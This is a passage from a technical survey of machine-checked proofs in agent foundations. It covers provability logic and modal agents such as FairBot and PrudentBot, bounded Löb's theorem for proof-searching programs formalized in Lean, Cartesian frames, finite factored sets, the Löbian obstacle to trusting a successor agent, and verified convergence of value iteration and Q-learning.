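GL also has a rule that if p is a theorem, so is □p. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the variables with sentences of arithmetic and reading □ as "PA proves". The easier half is that whatever GL proves holds for PA, and the printed proofs of Barasz and colleagues need only this half. The harder half is that GL proves every general law of provability that PA proves.

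A modal agent is one whose action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's actions, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. In the formulas below, x means "the opponent cooperates with me", y means "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot" and ⊥ is a contradiction. FairBot's formula is □x, and PrudentBot's is □x ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬y), where ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. When two modal agents meet, their formulas refer to each other. By GL's fixed-point theorem, the resulting equations have a solution, and all solutions are provably equivalent.

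We find the solution by evaluating the formulas at heights 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each height, □p counts as true if p is true at every lower height, so we can work upwards from 0. There are no heights below 0, so □p is true there for every p, even a contradiction. In the table, C means that the program named first cooperates and D means that it defects.

| Match | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | All greater heights |
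|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot using only PA, against its copy | C | D | D | D |

The program's actual action is the one in the last column. Height 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, and height 1 the possibility that PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. Both possibilities are false, but PA cannot rule them out, so it proves only what holds at every height. PA+1 rules out height 0, and PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1, also rules out height 1. The table therefore shows how strong a theory is needed to prove each result. PA+1 is enough to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving that PrudentBot defects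 against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

GL also has models that branch instead of forming a single line of heights. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) proves in Lean that the models without branches are enough for formulas that contain no variables, and a match between two modal agents always gives such a formula. Barasz and colleagues also checked their results with a program that two of them wrote. No kernel checks the program's output, so that output is weaker evidence than a formal proof.

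The modal description also shows why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts towards DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent's formula refers only to how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. The agent's formula therefore gives the same result for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot.

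Results about modal agents don't cover every program. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats two programs differently even when they provably behave alike. JustBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, but a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can, because it defects against JustBot while JustBot cooperates with it.

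### The formal proofs so far

Given Löb's theorem, FairBot's cooperation with itself takes one line of Lean:

```lean
theorem fairbots_cooperate {S : Type} (Provable : S → Prop)
    (imp : S → S → S) (box : S → S)
    (lob : ∀ A, Provable (imp (box A) A) → Provable A)
    (A : S) (fair : Provable (imp (box A) A)) :
    Provable A :=
  lob A fair
```

Here `S` is the type of sentences, `imp` builds an implication, and `box` stands for □. Like the checked version of Wakker's theorem, this theorem is conditional and assumes all the difficult parts as hypotheses. The hypothesis `lob` is Löb's theorem, and `fair` is the consequence of FairBot's definition that the proof uses. The code does not connect `Provable` or `box` with arithmetic. To remove the hypotheses, someone has to define PA, code its proofs as numbers, and prove D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma.

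In a Lean library called Foundation, Saitou and Noguchi proved both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem, the fixed-point theorem for GL and Solovay's theorem, all without `sorry`. They also proved that PA satisfies the conditions of these theorems. This rules out the possibility that the theorems apply to nothing of interest, as with Li's version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, whose continuity axiom is too strong.

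Foundation also has the tools to define FairBot. One of its theorems provides formulas that refer to their own code and take another input, which here would be the opponent's code. The hypothesis `fair` would follow from the definition, and Foundation's version of Löb's theorem would supply `lob`.

Some results in the project still have `sorry` in place of a complete proof. One is a stronger form of Solovay's theorem in which a single choice of arithmetical sentences works for every formula. Solovay's original theorem doesn't depend on it.

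Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier formalization of Solovay's theorem, but their survey lists several projects that covered other parts of the subject.

| Formalizer | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | Rocq | Incompleteness theorems, with several facts needed for the second assumed as axioms |
| Paulson | Isabelle | Both incompleteness theorems, using finite sets instead of numbers for the second |
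| Bailitis | Isabelle and Rocq | Löb's theorem, in Isabelle on top of Paulson's work |
| Maggesi and Perini Brogi | HOL Light | GL proves exactly the formulas that hold in all its finite models |

This line of work goes back to Natarajan Shankar's 1986 machine-checked proof of the first incompleteness theorem. Maggesi and Perini Brogi's development can also find simple GL proofs automatically, which Saitou and Noguchi acknowledge their own development cannot do.

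Formalizers have found errors in the literature on GL too. Working in Rocq, Férée and colleagues found and corrected a mistake in a published proof about removing a variable from a formula without losing what the formula implies about the other variables. Logicians had also argued for years over whether a standard procedure for simplifying GL proofs always finishes. Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito used Rocq to check a proof that one such procedure does.

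### Coding proofs as numbers

Most of the work in proving Löb's theorem for PA is in proving D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma, because the seven-line argument treats □ as a symbol with known properties. In arithmetic, □A has to be an actual formula about numbers, and the language of PA has only 0, 1, addition, multiplication, equality and "less than".

Even exponentiation is missing, so Saitou and Noguchi first had to define it from addition and multiplication. Powers of 2 let them refer to a number's binary digits, which they used to represent finite sets. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, with a 1 in positions 0, 2 and 3 counting from the right, so it represents the set {0, 2, 3}. From sets they built sequences, formulas and finally proofs. There is no standard way to do this, so each choice of coding needs its own lemmas, few of them interesting in themselves. Paulson avoided much of this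 work by using a theory of finite sets, but FairBot is defined to search for proofs in PA.

The hardest part is D3, which says that PA proves □A → □□A. Because the proof has to be in PA, it isn't enough to show in Lean that whenever PA proves A, it also proves □A. A direct approach would mean writing formal derivations in a copy of PA defined in Lean, about a second copy of PA coded as numbers. Saitou and Noguchi call this "hardly practical".

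They relied instead on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a sentence is provable from a theory if it is true in every model of that theory. They took an arbitrary model of a fragment of PA and reasoned about it with Lean's usual tools. Because the model was arbitrary, any sentence they showed to be true in it was true in every model, so the completeness theorem supplied the formal derivation. They still had to show that a sufficiently simple formula could define each notion they used, but Lean's automation handled most of these checks.

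Anyone reading a formal theorem about FairBot also needs to check which definition of provability it uses, because two definitions can pick out the same theorems and still behave differently. Under a definition due to J. Barkley Rosser, a proof of A counts only if no proof of "not A" comes before it in a fixed list of all proofs. If PA is consistent, this doesn't change which sentences are provable. However, Saitou and Noguchi proved in Lean that a theory can prove its own consistency when consistency is stated using Rosser's definition. PA then proves □ᴿ⊥ → ⊥, where □ᴿ is Rosser's version of provability. If Löb's theorem held for □ᴿ, PA would prove a contradiction. Löb's theorem therefore fails for □ᴿ, and so does the proof that FairBots cooperate, which depends on it.

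### ModalAgents and a claim without a printed proof

ModalAgents, a 2026 Lean project by Berns, is the closest match to the paper by Barasz and colleagues. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe the project as a formalization of Barasz and colleagues' modal agents with no limit on proof length. A web search on 6 December 2026 did not find the repository, so it is unclear whether it contains the theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot, or whether it connects GL to arithmetic as Foundation does. Duclaux and colleagues used Foundation for their own work on programs with bounded proof search, and *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine such programs in Lean.

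One claim in the original paper would be a good target for formalization, because Barasz and colleagues left out its proof after it "ballooned this section out of proportion". The claim is about a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. At heights 0 to K, WaitFairBot defects against everyone. At any greater height, it cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with it at every lower height from K upwards. The paper claims that no modal agent that defects against DefectBot can achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough.

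The method of heights gives a short argument. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so at every height from some n onwards. When K is at least n, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at height K, because its action there depends only on lower heights, where WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot. WaitFairBot then defects at every greater height too. PrudentBot therefore fails to cooperate with some agents that would have cooperated if it had, which is one reason Barasz and colleagues found no satisfactory sense in which it is the best modal agent.

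## What happens when the agents' proof search is bounded?

DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit on its proof search. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares it with CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects.

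The budget k can change the outcome. Ten symbols are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, so CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot and scores 0, while CupodBot(10⁹) finds a proof and defects. With a tiny budget, every search fails and both programs take their default actions. The table lists the first-named program's action first.

| Match | Tiny budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot against DupocBot | C​, D | C, C |
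| CupodBot against DefectBot | C, D | D, D |
| DupocBot against its copy | D, D | C, C |
| CupodBot against its copy | C, C | D, D |
| DupocBot against CupodBot | D, C | D, C |

### Löb's theorem with a budget

Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two DupocBots cooperate when their proof budget k is large. Most people expect them to defect at any budget, because each seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, which would exhaust any finite k. When Critch and his co-authors later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted defection.

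Let □ₖA mean "A has a proof of at most k symbols", and let A(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system proves, for all k at once, that □ₖA(k) → A(k). Then, by Critch's theorem, the system proves A(k) for every k above some threshold. The theorem also holds if the hypothesis covers only shorter proofs, such as those of at most k/2 symbols, provided the limit grows fast enough with k.

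For two DupocBots, A(k) is the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". DupocBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of A(k), so □ₖA(k) → A(k) follows from its source code.

The proof of the theorem resembles the seven-line proof of Löb's theorem, but it has to keep count of symbols. Assume that the system can verify a proof of n symbols using a number of symbols proportional to n. Let m be √k, rounded down. A version of the diagonal lemma supplies a formula L(k) that is equivalent, for every k, to □ₘL(k) → A(k). The argument then runs as follows, for large k:

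1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols. The system can verify that proof in a multiple of √k symbols, which is less than k/2.
2. Putting together the proof of L(k), its verification and the definition of L(k) gives a proof of A(k). Its length is at most √k + k/2 plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k.
3. DupocBot finds this proof and cooperates, so A(k) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish □ₘL(k) → A(k), which is equivalent to L(k). The system can therefore prove L(k) for all large k at once, in a proof of some fixed length.
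5. To prove L(k) for one particular k, it is enough to insert k into the general proof. Writing k in binary adds a multiple of log k symbols, so the result has fewer than √k symbols.
6. L(k) therefore has a short enough proof, and A(k) follows by steps 1 to 3.

The regress never starts, because L(k) refers to its own provability directly instead of passing through one level of reasoning after another.

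Two DupocBots with a large budget form a program equilibrium. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a player who switches to another program scores at most 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

As with FairBots, the two programs can have different code, and their budgets can differ. A proof about DupocBot(n) normally has to include n, which takes about log₂ n binary digits, and a program with a small budget might not have room for them. Critch therefore adds an allowance to each program's budget that grows with the length of its opponent's code. If the allowance is large enough, any two programs that each cooperate when they find a proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate with each other once both budgets pass a threshold.

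*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* also draws a lesson for causal decision theory. Suppose the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither answer can affect the other, so a causal argument suggests that each program would do better to print D. Critch replies that no program can defect against this opponent while the opponent cooperates, so the better outcome was never available. A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the opponent has already finished reading the source code when the program prints its answer.

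Running the search is difficult because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. However, the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs tried a stored copy of the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. They left it as an open problem to build such a pair in HOL or Coq and run it on an ordinary computer.

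### The proof system in Lean

Critch's two papers describe properties that a proof system should have but don't settle on one system. The most demanding property, from step 1, is that the system can verify its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues chose a system, S, and formalized it in Lean on top of the Foundation library. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* had already covered all 45 pairings of its nine programs.

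S is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, for the two actions. It also has an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. S proves no new facts about numbers, because any model of Peano arithmetic becomes a model of S once we assign 0 to one constant and 1 to the other.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that S can verify a proof of n symbols using a number of symbols bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in n. This is a bounded form of the derivability condition D3, and it takes up more than half of their code. Before they proved it, their versions of bounded Löb and of DupocBot's cooperation with its copy were conditional theorems.

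A polynomial bound is weaker than the proportional one that Critch and colleagues assumed, but it is enough. The argument still works with the twentieth root of k in place of √k, because the root outgrows log k and its sixteenth power, k^0.8, is below k/2 for large k. With the weaker bound, though, k may have to be very large. The argument requires (log₂ k)¹⁶ to be less than k, and even if every constant in the bounds were 1, that would hold only from about k = 3 × 10³² onwards. The true threshold could be far lower, but the Lean theorem proves only that one exists.

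Programs in the formalization belong to an inductive type, which is a type defined by listing every way to build its members. A program may be a constant action, for example, or a simulation of another program, or a proof search with one branch for success and one for failure. In this language, DupocBot and CupodBot look roughly like this:

```lean
def DupocBot (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k (.plays .opp .self .C) (.const .C) (.const .D)

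def CupodBot (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k (.plays .opp .self .D) (.const .D) (.const .C)
```

The program tries to prove the formula after `k`, where `.opp` stands for the opponent and `.self` for the program itself. The two constants are the actions it takes if the search succeeds and if it fails. Critch and colleagues wanted results that hold for programs in any language, but a Lean theorem about "every program" here covers only members of `Prog`.

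A relation called the evaluator specifies what each program plays. Programs can simulate programs that run further simulations, so the evaluator takes an amount of fuel that limits how far it can go. A program plays an action if some amount of fuel produces that action, and extra fuel never changes the answer. The evaluator branches on whether a proof of at most k symbols exists, without searching for one, so Duclaux and colleagues had to prove each outcome instead of computing it.

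Their proofs contain no `sorry` and depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who trusts Foundation can find out what the theorems mean by reading ten more definitions.

| Definition | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Language and theory | Peano arithmetic, the two action constants and their axiom |
| Proof length | How to count the symbols in a proof |
| Bounded box | The formula for "has a proof of at most k symbols" |
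| Program codes | How programs become numbers |
| Names of programs | How a sentence refers to a program |
| Names of formulas | How a sentence refers to a formula inside a box |
| Templates | How a search's target becomes a formula with open slots |
| Guard | The exact sentence that a search looks for |
| Substitution | How simulated programs refer to the players in the outer match |
| Evaluator | What a program plays |

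A mistake in one of these definitions could change what the theorems are about while leaving every proof valid. For instance, if proof length counted lines instead of symbols, a single line could hold a formula of any size, and there might be infinitely many proofs within the budget. The definition used here counts every symbol in every formula of the proof, so each search is finite.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

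Critch and colleagues conjectured that when k is large, DupocBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates when they play each other. The natural argument is that the two programs are mirror images and so must take opposite actions. If DupocBot cooperated, CupodBot would therefore defect. But DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and a sound system cannot prove a false sentence.

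The argument is incomplete because the symmetry it relies on "isn't quite valid". Swapping C (cooperate) and D (defect) in the two programs does not swap them inside the proof checker that both use. If the checker represents C by 0 and D by 1, a proof about cooperation need not correspond to an equally long proof about defection. One search might then succeed while the other fails, and the programs would both cooperate or both defect.

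The symmetry is exact in S, because swapping c_C and c_D throughout any proof in S gives another proof in S with the same number of symbols. The axioms of Peano arithmetic contain neither constant, and the rules of logic apply to all constants alike. S includes the extra axiom in both orders, so the swap turns each version into the other.

Sentences normally refer to a program by its code number, and swapping the constants does not change that number, so the swapped sentence would still be about the original program. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by building the names of a program and its mirror image from a single shared number and the constants c_C and c_D, whose order shows which program is meant. Swapping the constants then turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

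In this match, the programs search for proofs of the following sentences:

- DupocBot's target: CupodBot(k) plays C against DupocBot(k).
- CupodBot's target: DupocBot(k) plays D against CupodBot(k).

The swap turns each sentence into the other, so either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does. If both had one, DupocBot would find its proof and play C. But CupodBot would have a proof that DupocBot plays D, which is impossible because S proves only true sentences. Both searches therefore fail, DupocBot defects by default, and CupodBot cooperates by default. The Lean statement is short:

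```lean
theorem outcome_DupocBot_vs_CupodBot :
  OutcomeSpecA .universal (bot DupocBot) (bot CupodBot) (some (.D, .C))
```

`.universal` means that the result holds for every k. The original conjecture covered only large k, but it applied to any proof system with the properties that Critch and colleagues listed. Duclaux and colleagues settled it for S, and their argument does not work for a system that treats the two actions even slightly differently.

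### An "easy" example with the wrong answer

Critch and colleagues also studied programs that reason about conditionals. DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", searches for a proof of at most k symbols that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. In Example 5.3(a) of their paper, which they marked "easy", DIMCID plays against CooperateBot. They answered that both cooperate, which seems obvious, since CooperateBot never defects.

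Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against CooperateBot once k is large enough. In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is true. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be extended, with a few more symbols, into a proof of the sentence whose proof makes DIMCID defect. Bounded Löb then implies that DIMCID defects. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent being CooperateBot, so DIMCID defects against every program when k is large enough.

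Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q, so p holds exactly when □ₖ(p ∨ q) does. The printed refutation goes straight from □ₖp to □ₖ(p ∨ q) without counting the few extra symbols needed to get from p to p ∨ q. Starting with a proof of p of at most k/2 symbols leaves room for them. Critch and colleagues used this device in the same paper to prove that DIMCID defects against its own copy.

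Their answer to the example is still correct for a tiny k, when DIMCID finds no proof and cooperates by default. The trouble at larger budgets comes from "implies". DIMCID's designer presumably wanted it to consider what its opponent would do if it cooperated, but the formula is also true if DIMCID does not cooperate. Functional decision theory has the same difficulty with acts that an agent provably does not choose.

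It is unclear whether formalization helped to find the error. Duclaux and colleagues present the refutation as a direct use of Löb's theorem and do not report that a failed Lean proof led them to it. The argument is short enough to find by hand. Formalization would at least have kept the wrong answer from being accepted, because nobody could have proved in Lean that both programs cooperate for all large k.

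The correction also resolves another of the open problems from 2022, how DupocBot and DIMCID play against each other. DIMCID defects when k is large, so DupocBot cannot find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, and it defects too.

### Proving that a search fails

Some matches remain undecided because one program would have to prove that another program's search fails, and such a proof can need more symbols than the search allows. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. The search therefore fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects against its copy is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

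CupodTrollBot(k) shows how this can leave a match undecided. It searches for a proof that its opponent is literally the program CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot(k) the search must fail, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will also cooperate if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. Proving that DupocBot and CupodBot are different programs is easy, but DupocBot needs a proof that S has no short proof that they are the same.

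That is a claim about consistency, because anything follows from a contradiction. If S could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more symbols would turn that proof into a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot. Ruling out the second proof therefore rules out the first. If DupocBot succeeds, S can prove in about k symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long.

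S can prove for any particular n that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that S needs at least n^ε symbols to prove this, for some ε greater than 0. Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether about n symbols are enough the bounded consistency problem, and they know of no answer to it. The exact length matters because both programs have the same budget. DupocBot(k) could not find a proof of 2k symbols, but a DupocBot with a much larger budget than its opponent could.

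Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table. For the other nine, they proved in Lean what happens if the necessary proof fits within the budget and what happens if it does not. For example, when DupocBot plays CupodTrollBot, both cooperate if the proof fits, but only CupodTrollBot cooperates if it does not. The table shows the outcomes for when the proof does not fit, but this is a presentation convention that none of the theorems assumes.

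The same problem affects the match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and colleagues had left this match open, ruling out only the outcome in which CupodBot defects and CIMCIC cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved how the answers to two questions about proof length determine which of the other three outcomes occurs, but could not answer the questions.

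Critch and colleagues had also asked whether PrudentBot has a bounded version. Duclaux and colleagues defined one that limits each of PrudentBot's two proof searches to k symbols. The second search is about DefectBot. The bounded version defects against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot should, but the outcomes of its matches against DupocBot and a copy of itself depend on the bounded consistency problem. If the necessary proofs fit within the limit, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, both defect.

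The original PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by using PA+1 for its second search. Duclaux and colleagues use the same system for every search, so they can only give their version a larger budget. A bounded PrudentBot that uses a stronger system for its second search looks more promising. If that system included the consistency of S as an axiom, a proof that DupocBot defects against DefectBot should need few symbols beyond those needed to write k.

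## Which models of agents and of learning have been checked?

DupocBot and similar agents are programs, so theorems about them depend on details such as how to count the symbols in a proof. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed Cartesian frames, a model of agency that leaves out the code. A Cartesian frame consists of the options open to an agent, the options open to its environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of options. The computer scientist Ramana Kumar formalized the theory in HOL.

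### Cartesian frames

In this frame, the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella and the environment chooses the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

In Lean, the definition and two of the basic notions would look like this:

```lean
structure Frame (W : Type) where
  Agent : Type
  Env : Type
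  eval : Agent → Env → W

def Frame.Ensures {W : Type} (C : Frame W) (S : Set W) : Prop :=
  ∃ a, ∀ e, C.eval a e ∈ S

def Frame.Controls {W : Type} (C : Frame W) (S : Set W) : Prop :=
  C.Ensures S ∧ C.Ensures Sᶜ
```

An agent can ensure a set of worlds S if one of its options leads to a world in S whatever the environment does. It controls S if it can ensure S and can also ensure the complement, `Sᶜ`. The agent in the table controls whether it has an umbrella but not the weather.

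An agent can observe S if, for any two of its options a and b, it also has an option that gives the same result as a when the world is in S and the same result as b otherwise. The agent in the table cannot observe rain, because it has no option of carrying an umbrella only if it rains. If we add that option and the option of carrying one only if it is sunny, the agent can observe rain.

An agent cannot both control and observe the same set of worlds S if its environment has at least one option. Suppose the agent controls S, so that it has an option a that ensures S and an option b that ensures the complement of S. If it could also observe S, it would have an option c that acts like b when the world is in S and like a otherwise. If c led to a world in S, b would lead to the same world, but b never leads to S. If c led to a world outside S, a would lead to the same world, but a always leads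 to S.

Garrabrant's posts prove many such results, often in a single word. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) originally included a false claim about sums of frames. In a sum, the agent first chooses which of two games to play and then plays it. The claim was that the agent of a sum controls exactly what it could control in one game or the other. Kumar posted a counterexample with two possible worlds, x and y.

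| | First environment option | Second environment option |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, option a | y | x |
| Game 1, option b | x | x |
| Game 2, option a | x | y |
| Game 2, option b | y | y |

In game 1 the agent can guarantee x but not y, and in game 2 it can guarantee y but not x, so it controls nothing in either game. An agent that chooses the game can guarantee whichever world it likes. Garrabrant deleted the claim and wrote, "This is the danger of 'Trivial' proofs." Five claims in the post still have only the word "Trivial" as their proof.

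Kumar did not say whether HOL had led him to the counterexample. A proof assistant would at least have rejected the one-word proof. Even a simple search would have found the counterexample, because there are only 16 two-by-two frames over two worlds, which give 256 ordered pairs to try.

Later in the series, Garrabrant gave eight definitions of observability and argued that they are equivalent, but readers found exceptions. The list *cartesian frames definitions* includes a frame called null, in which neither the agent nor the environment has any options. One definition of observability combines smaller frames by letting the environment choose between them, and combining null with itself this way gives null. Another combines them as a team, and a team of two nulls has an environment with one option. Null therefore satisfies one definition but not the other.

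Making an exception for agents without options restored the equivalence. Garrabrant also had to require at least one possible world. One proof had treated environment options with identical effects as a single option, and a reader repaired it by merging such duplicates first. These corrections don't change what the theory implies about an ordinary agent, but a formal proof has to cover the cases they concern.

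At a talk in 2021, a listener asked Kumar why HOL was a good system for this work. He replied that it was mainly because the work could be done in HOL and he knew the system and its logic well. By then he had made the Cartesian frames proofs public and was formalizing Garrabrant's next theory, finite factored sets. It is unclear how far he got with that formalization.

### Finite factored sets

The numbers 0 to 3 can be divided by size and by parity.

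| | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1 |
| Large | 2 | 3 |

A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization, which is a collection of divisions of the set, called factors, such that choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one element. For example, size ({0, 1} or {2, 3}) and parity (even or odd) form a factorization of {0, 1, 2, 3}, because each combination of size and parity picks out exactly one number. Dividing the set into {0, 1, 2} and {3} would not work alongside parity, because no number is both even and in {3}.

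Garrabrant uses factors to define time. The history of a property is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of size is just size. Whether a number is outer (0 or 3) or inner (1 or 2) depends on both size and parity, so that property's history contains both factors. One property comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so size comes before being outer.

This definition makes sense only if there is a single smallest set. Suppose H₁ and H₂ are two sets of factors that each determine the same property, and two elements s and t agree on all the factors that H₁ and H₂ share. Because every combination of answers occurs, some element u agrees with s on H₁ and with t on every other factor. Then u matches s on the property, because they agree on H₁, and matches t, because they agree on H₂. The shared factors therefore determine the property, and repeating the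 argument leads to a unique smallest set.

Two properties are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) proved that conditional orthogonality is equivalent to conditional independence in every probability distribution on the factored set under which the factors are independent of one another.

The word "all" matters because a formal statement that required independence in just one distribution would be false. Size and being outer are not orthogonal, since both histories contain size. If half the numbers drawn are even, small and large numbers are each outer half the time, so the two properties happen to be independent. But if 90% are even, a small number is outer 90% of the time and a large one only 10% of the time.

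Once we learn a condition, there may be no smallest set of factors that determines a variable. Suppose we learn that the number is outer. It must then be either small and even or large and odd, so size alone determines its size, and so does parity alone. These two sets of factors have nothing in common, so there is no smallest one. Garrabrant's definition of conditional history therefore requires that we can check the condition separately on the factors inside the history and on those outside it. Both sizes and both parities are compatible with being outer, so separate checks would accept 1, which is small and odd but not outer. The conditional history must contain both factors to rule this out.

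The theorem resembles a standard result about Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A rule called d-separation identifies which variables in such a graph must be independent given others. Garrabrant's version starts from a set of possible worlds instead of a list of variables, so it can handle variables that are functions of one another.

### Trusting a successor

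In 2015 Kumar and Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used HOL on a problem about agents that replace themselves. In the problem, an agent that acts only when it can prove the action is safe is considering whether to hand control to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic.

The agent can prove that if its successor takes action b, then the logic proves "b is safe". To trust the successor, it needs to conclude that b really is safe. With □ for provability in their shared logic, the missing step is

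□(b is safe) → b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, the logic proves this implication only if it already proves that b is safe. The agent would therefore have to check every action its successor might take, and a successor is of little use if the agent must do all its reasoning in advance. The logic also cannot prove the implication for every sentence, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

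An agent with a stronger logic than its successor's can avoid the problem, because it may be able to prove that everything the weaker logic proves is true. But the successor then needs a still weaker logic for its own successor, so the logic would weaken with each replacement.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of the missing step in HOL4. Given a statement φ, their tool produces a theorem that if HOL proves φ, then φ holds. It relies on a large-cardinal assumption, which supplies a set bigger than any that HOL's own axioms guarantee. The argument has three parts:

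1. The large set makes it possible to build a model of HOL inside HOL.
2. HOL is sound, so everything it proves is true in that model.
3. The tool proves, for the particular φ, that φ means the same inside the model as outside it.

The theorem doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because it covers only proofs of φ that don't use the extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method to systems that can replace themselves repeatedly, using an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions.

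The soundness of HOL in the second part is itself a substantial theorem. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, gives HOL a formal semantics and proves that the inference rules in HOL Light's kernel are sound. John Harrison had already verified all the rules except those for making definitions, which Kumar and colleagues added. They also proved that an implementation of the kernel in the programming language CakeML follows the rules, so the soundness proof extends to a runnable program.

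### Decisions over time

The standard model of repeated choice is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A reward that arrives one step later counts for a fraction γ as much.

Value iteration finds the highest total reward that the agent can expect from each state. It starts with any guess V and repeatedly replaces V(s) with

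max over a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)·V(s′)].

Suppose an agent can either earn 1 and carry on or take 5 and stop, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Carrying on forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Starting from a guess of 0, value iteration gives 5, then 5.5, then 5.95. Stopping looks better in the first round, and carrying on looks better from the second round onwards. The error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each round, from 5 to 4.5 to 4.05.

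The same thing happens in any finite MDP. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, one round of value iteration leaves them at most γd apart, so all guesses converge to the same answer. Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz verified value iteration in Isabelle, and a project called CertRL proved its convergence in Rocq.

Value iteration needs to know the rewards and the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning is for agents that don't know them and have to learn from experience. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of how good each action is in each state. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, it changes the estimate to

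Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and α is a step size that shrinks over time. Zhang, in *RL Theory in Lean*, proved in Lean that Q-learning converges with probability 1. Zhang proved the same for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features of the state. Each algorithm has one theorem for independent samples and another for samples from a Markov chain, where each state depends on the one before.

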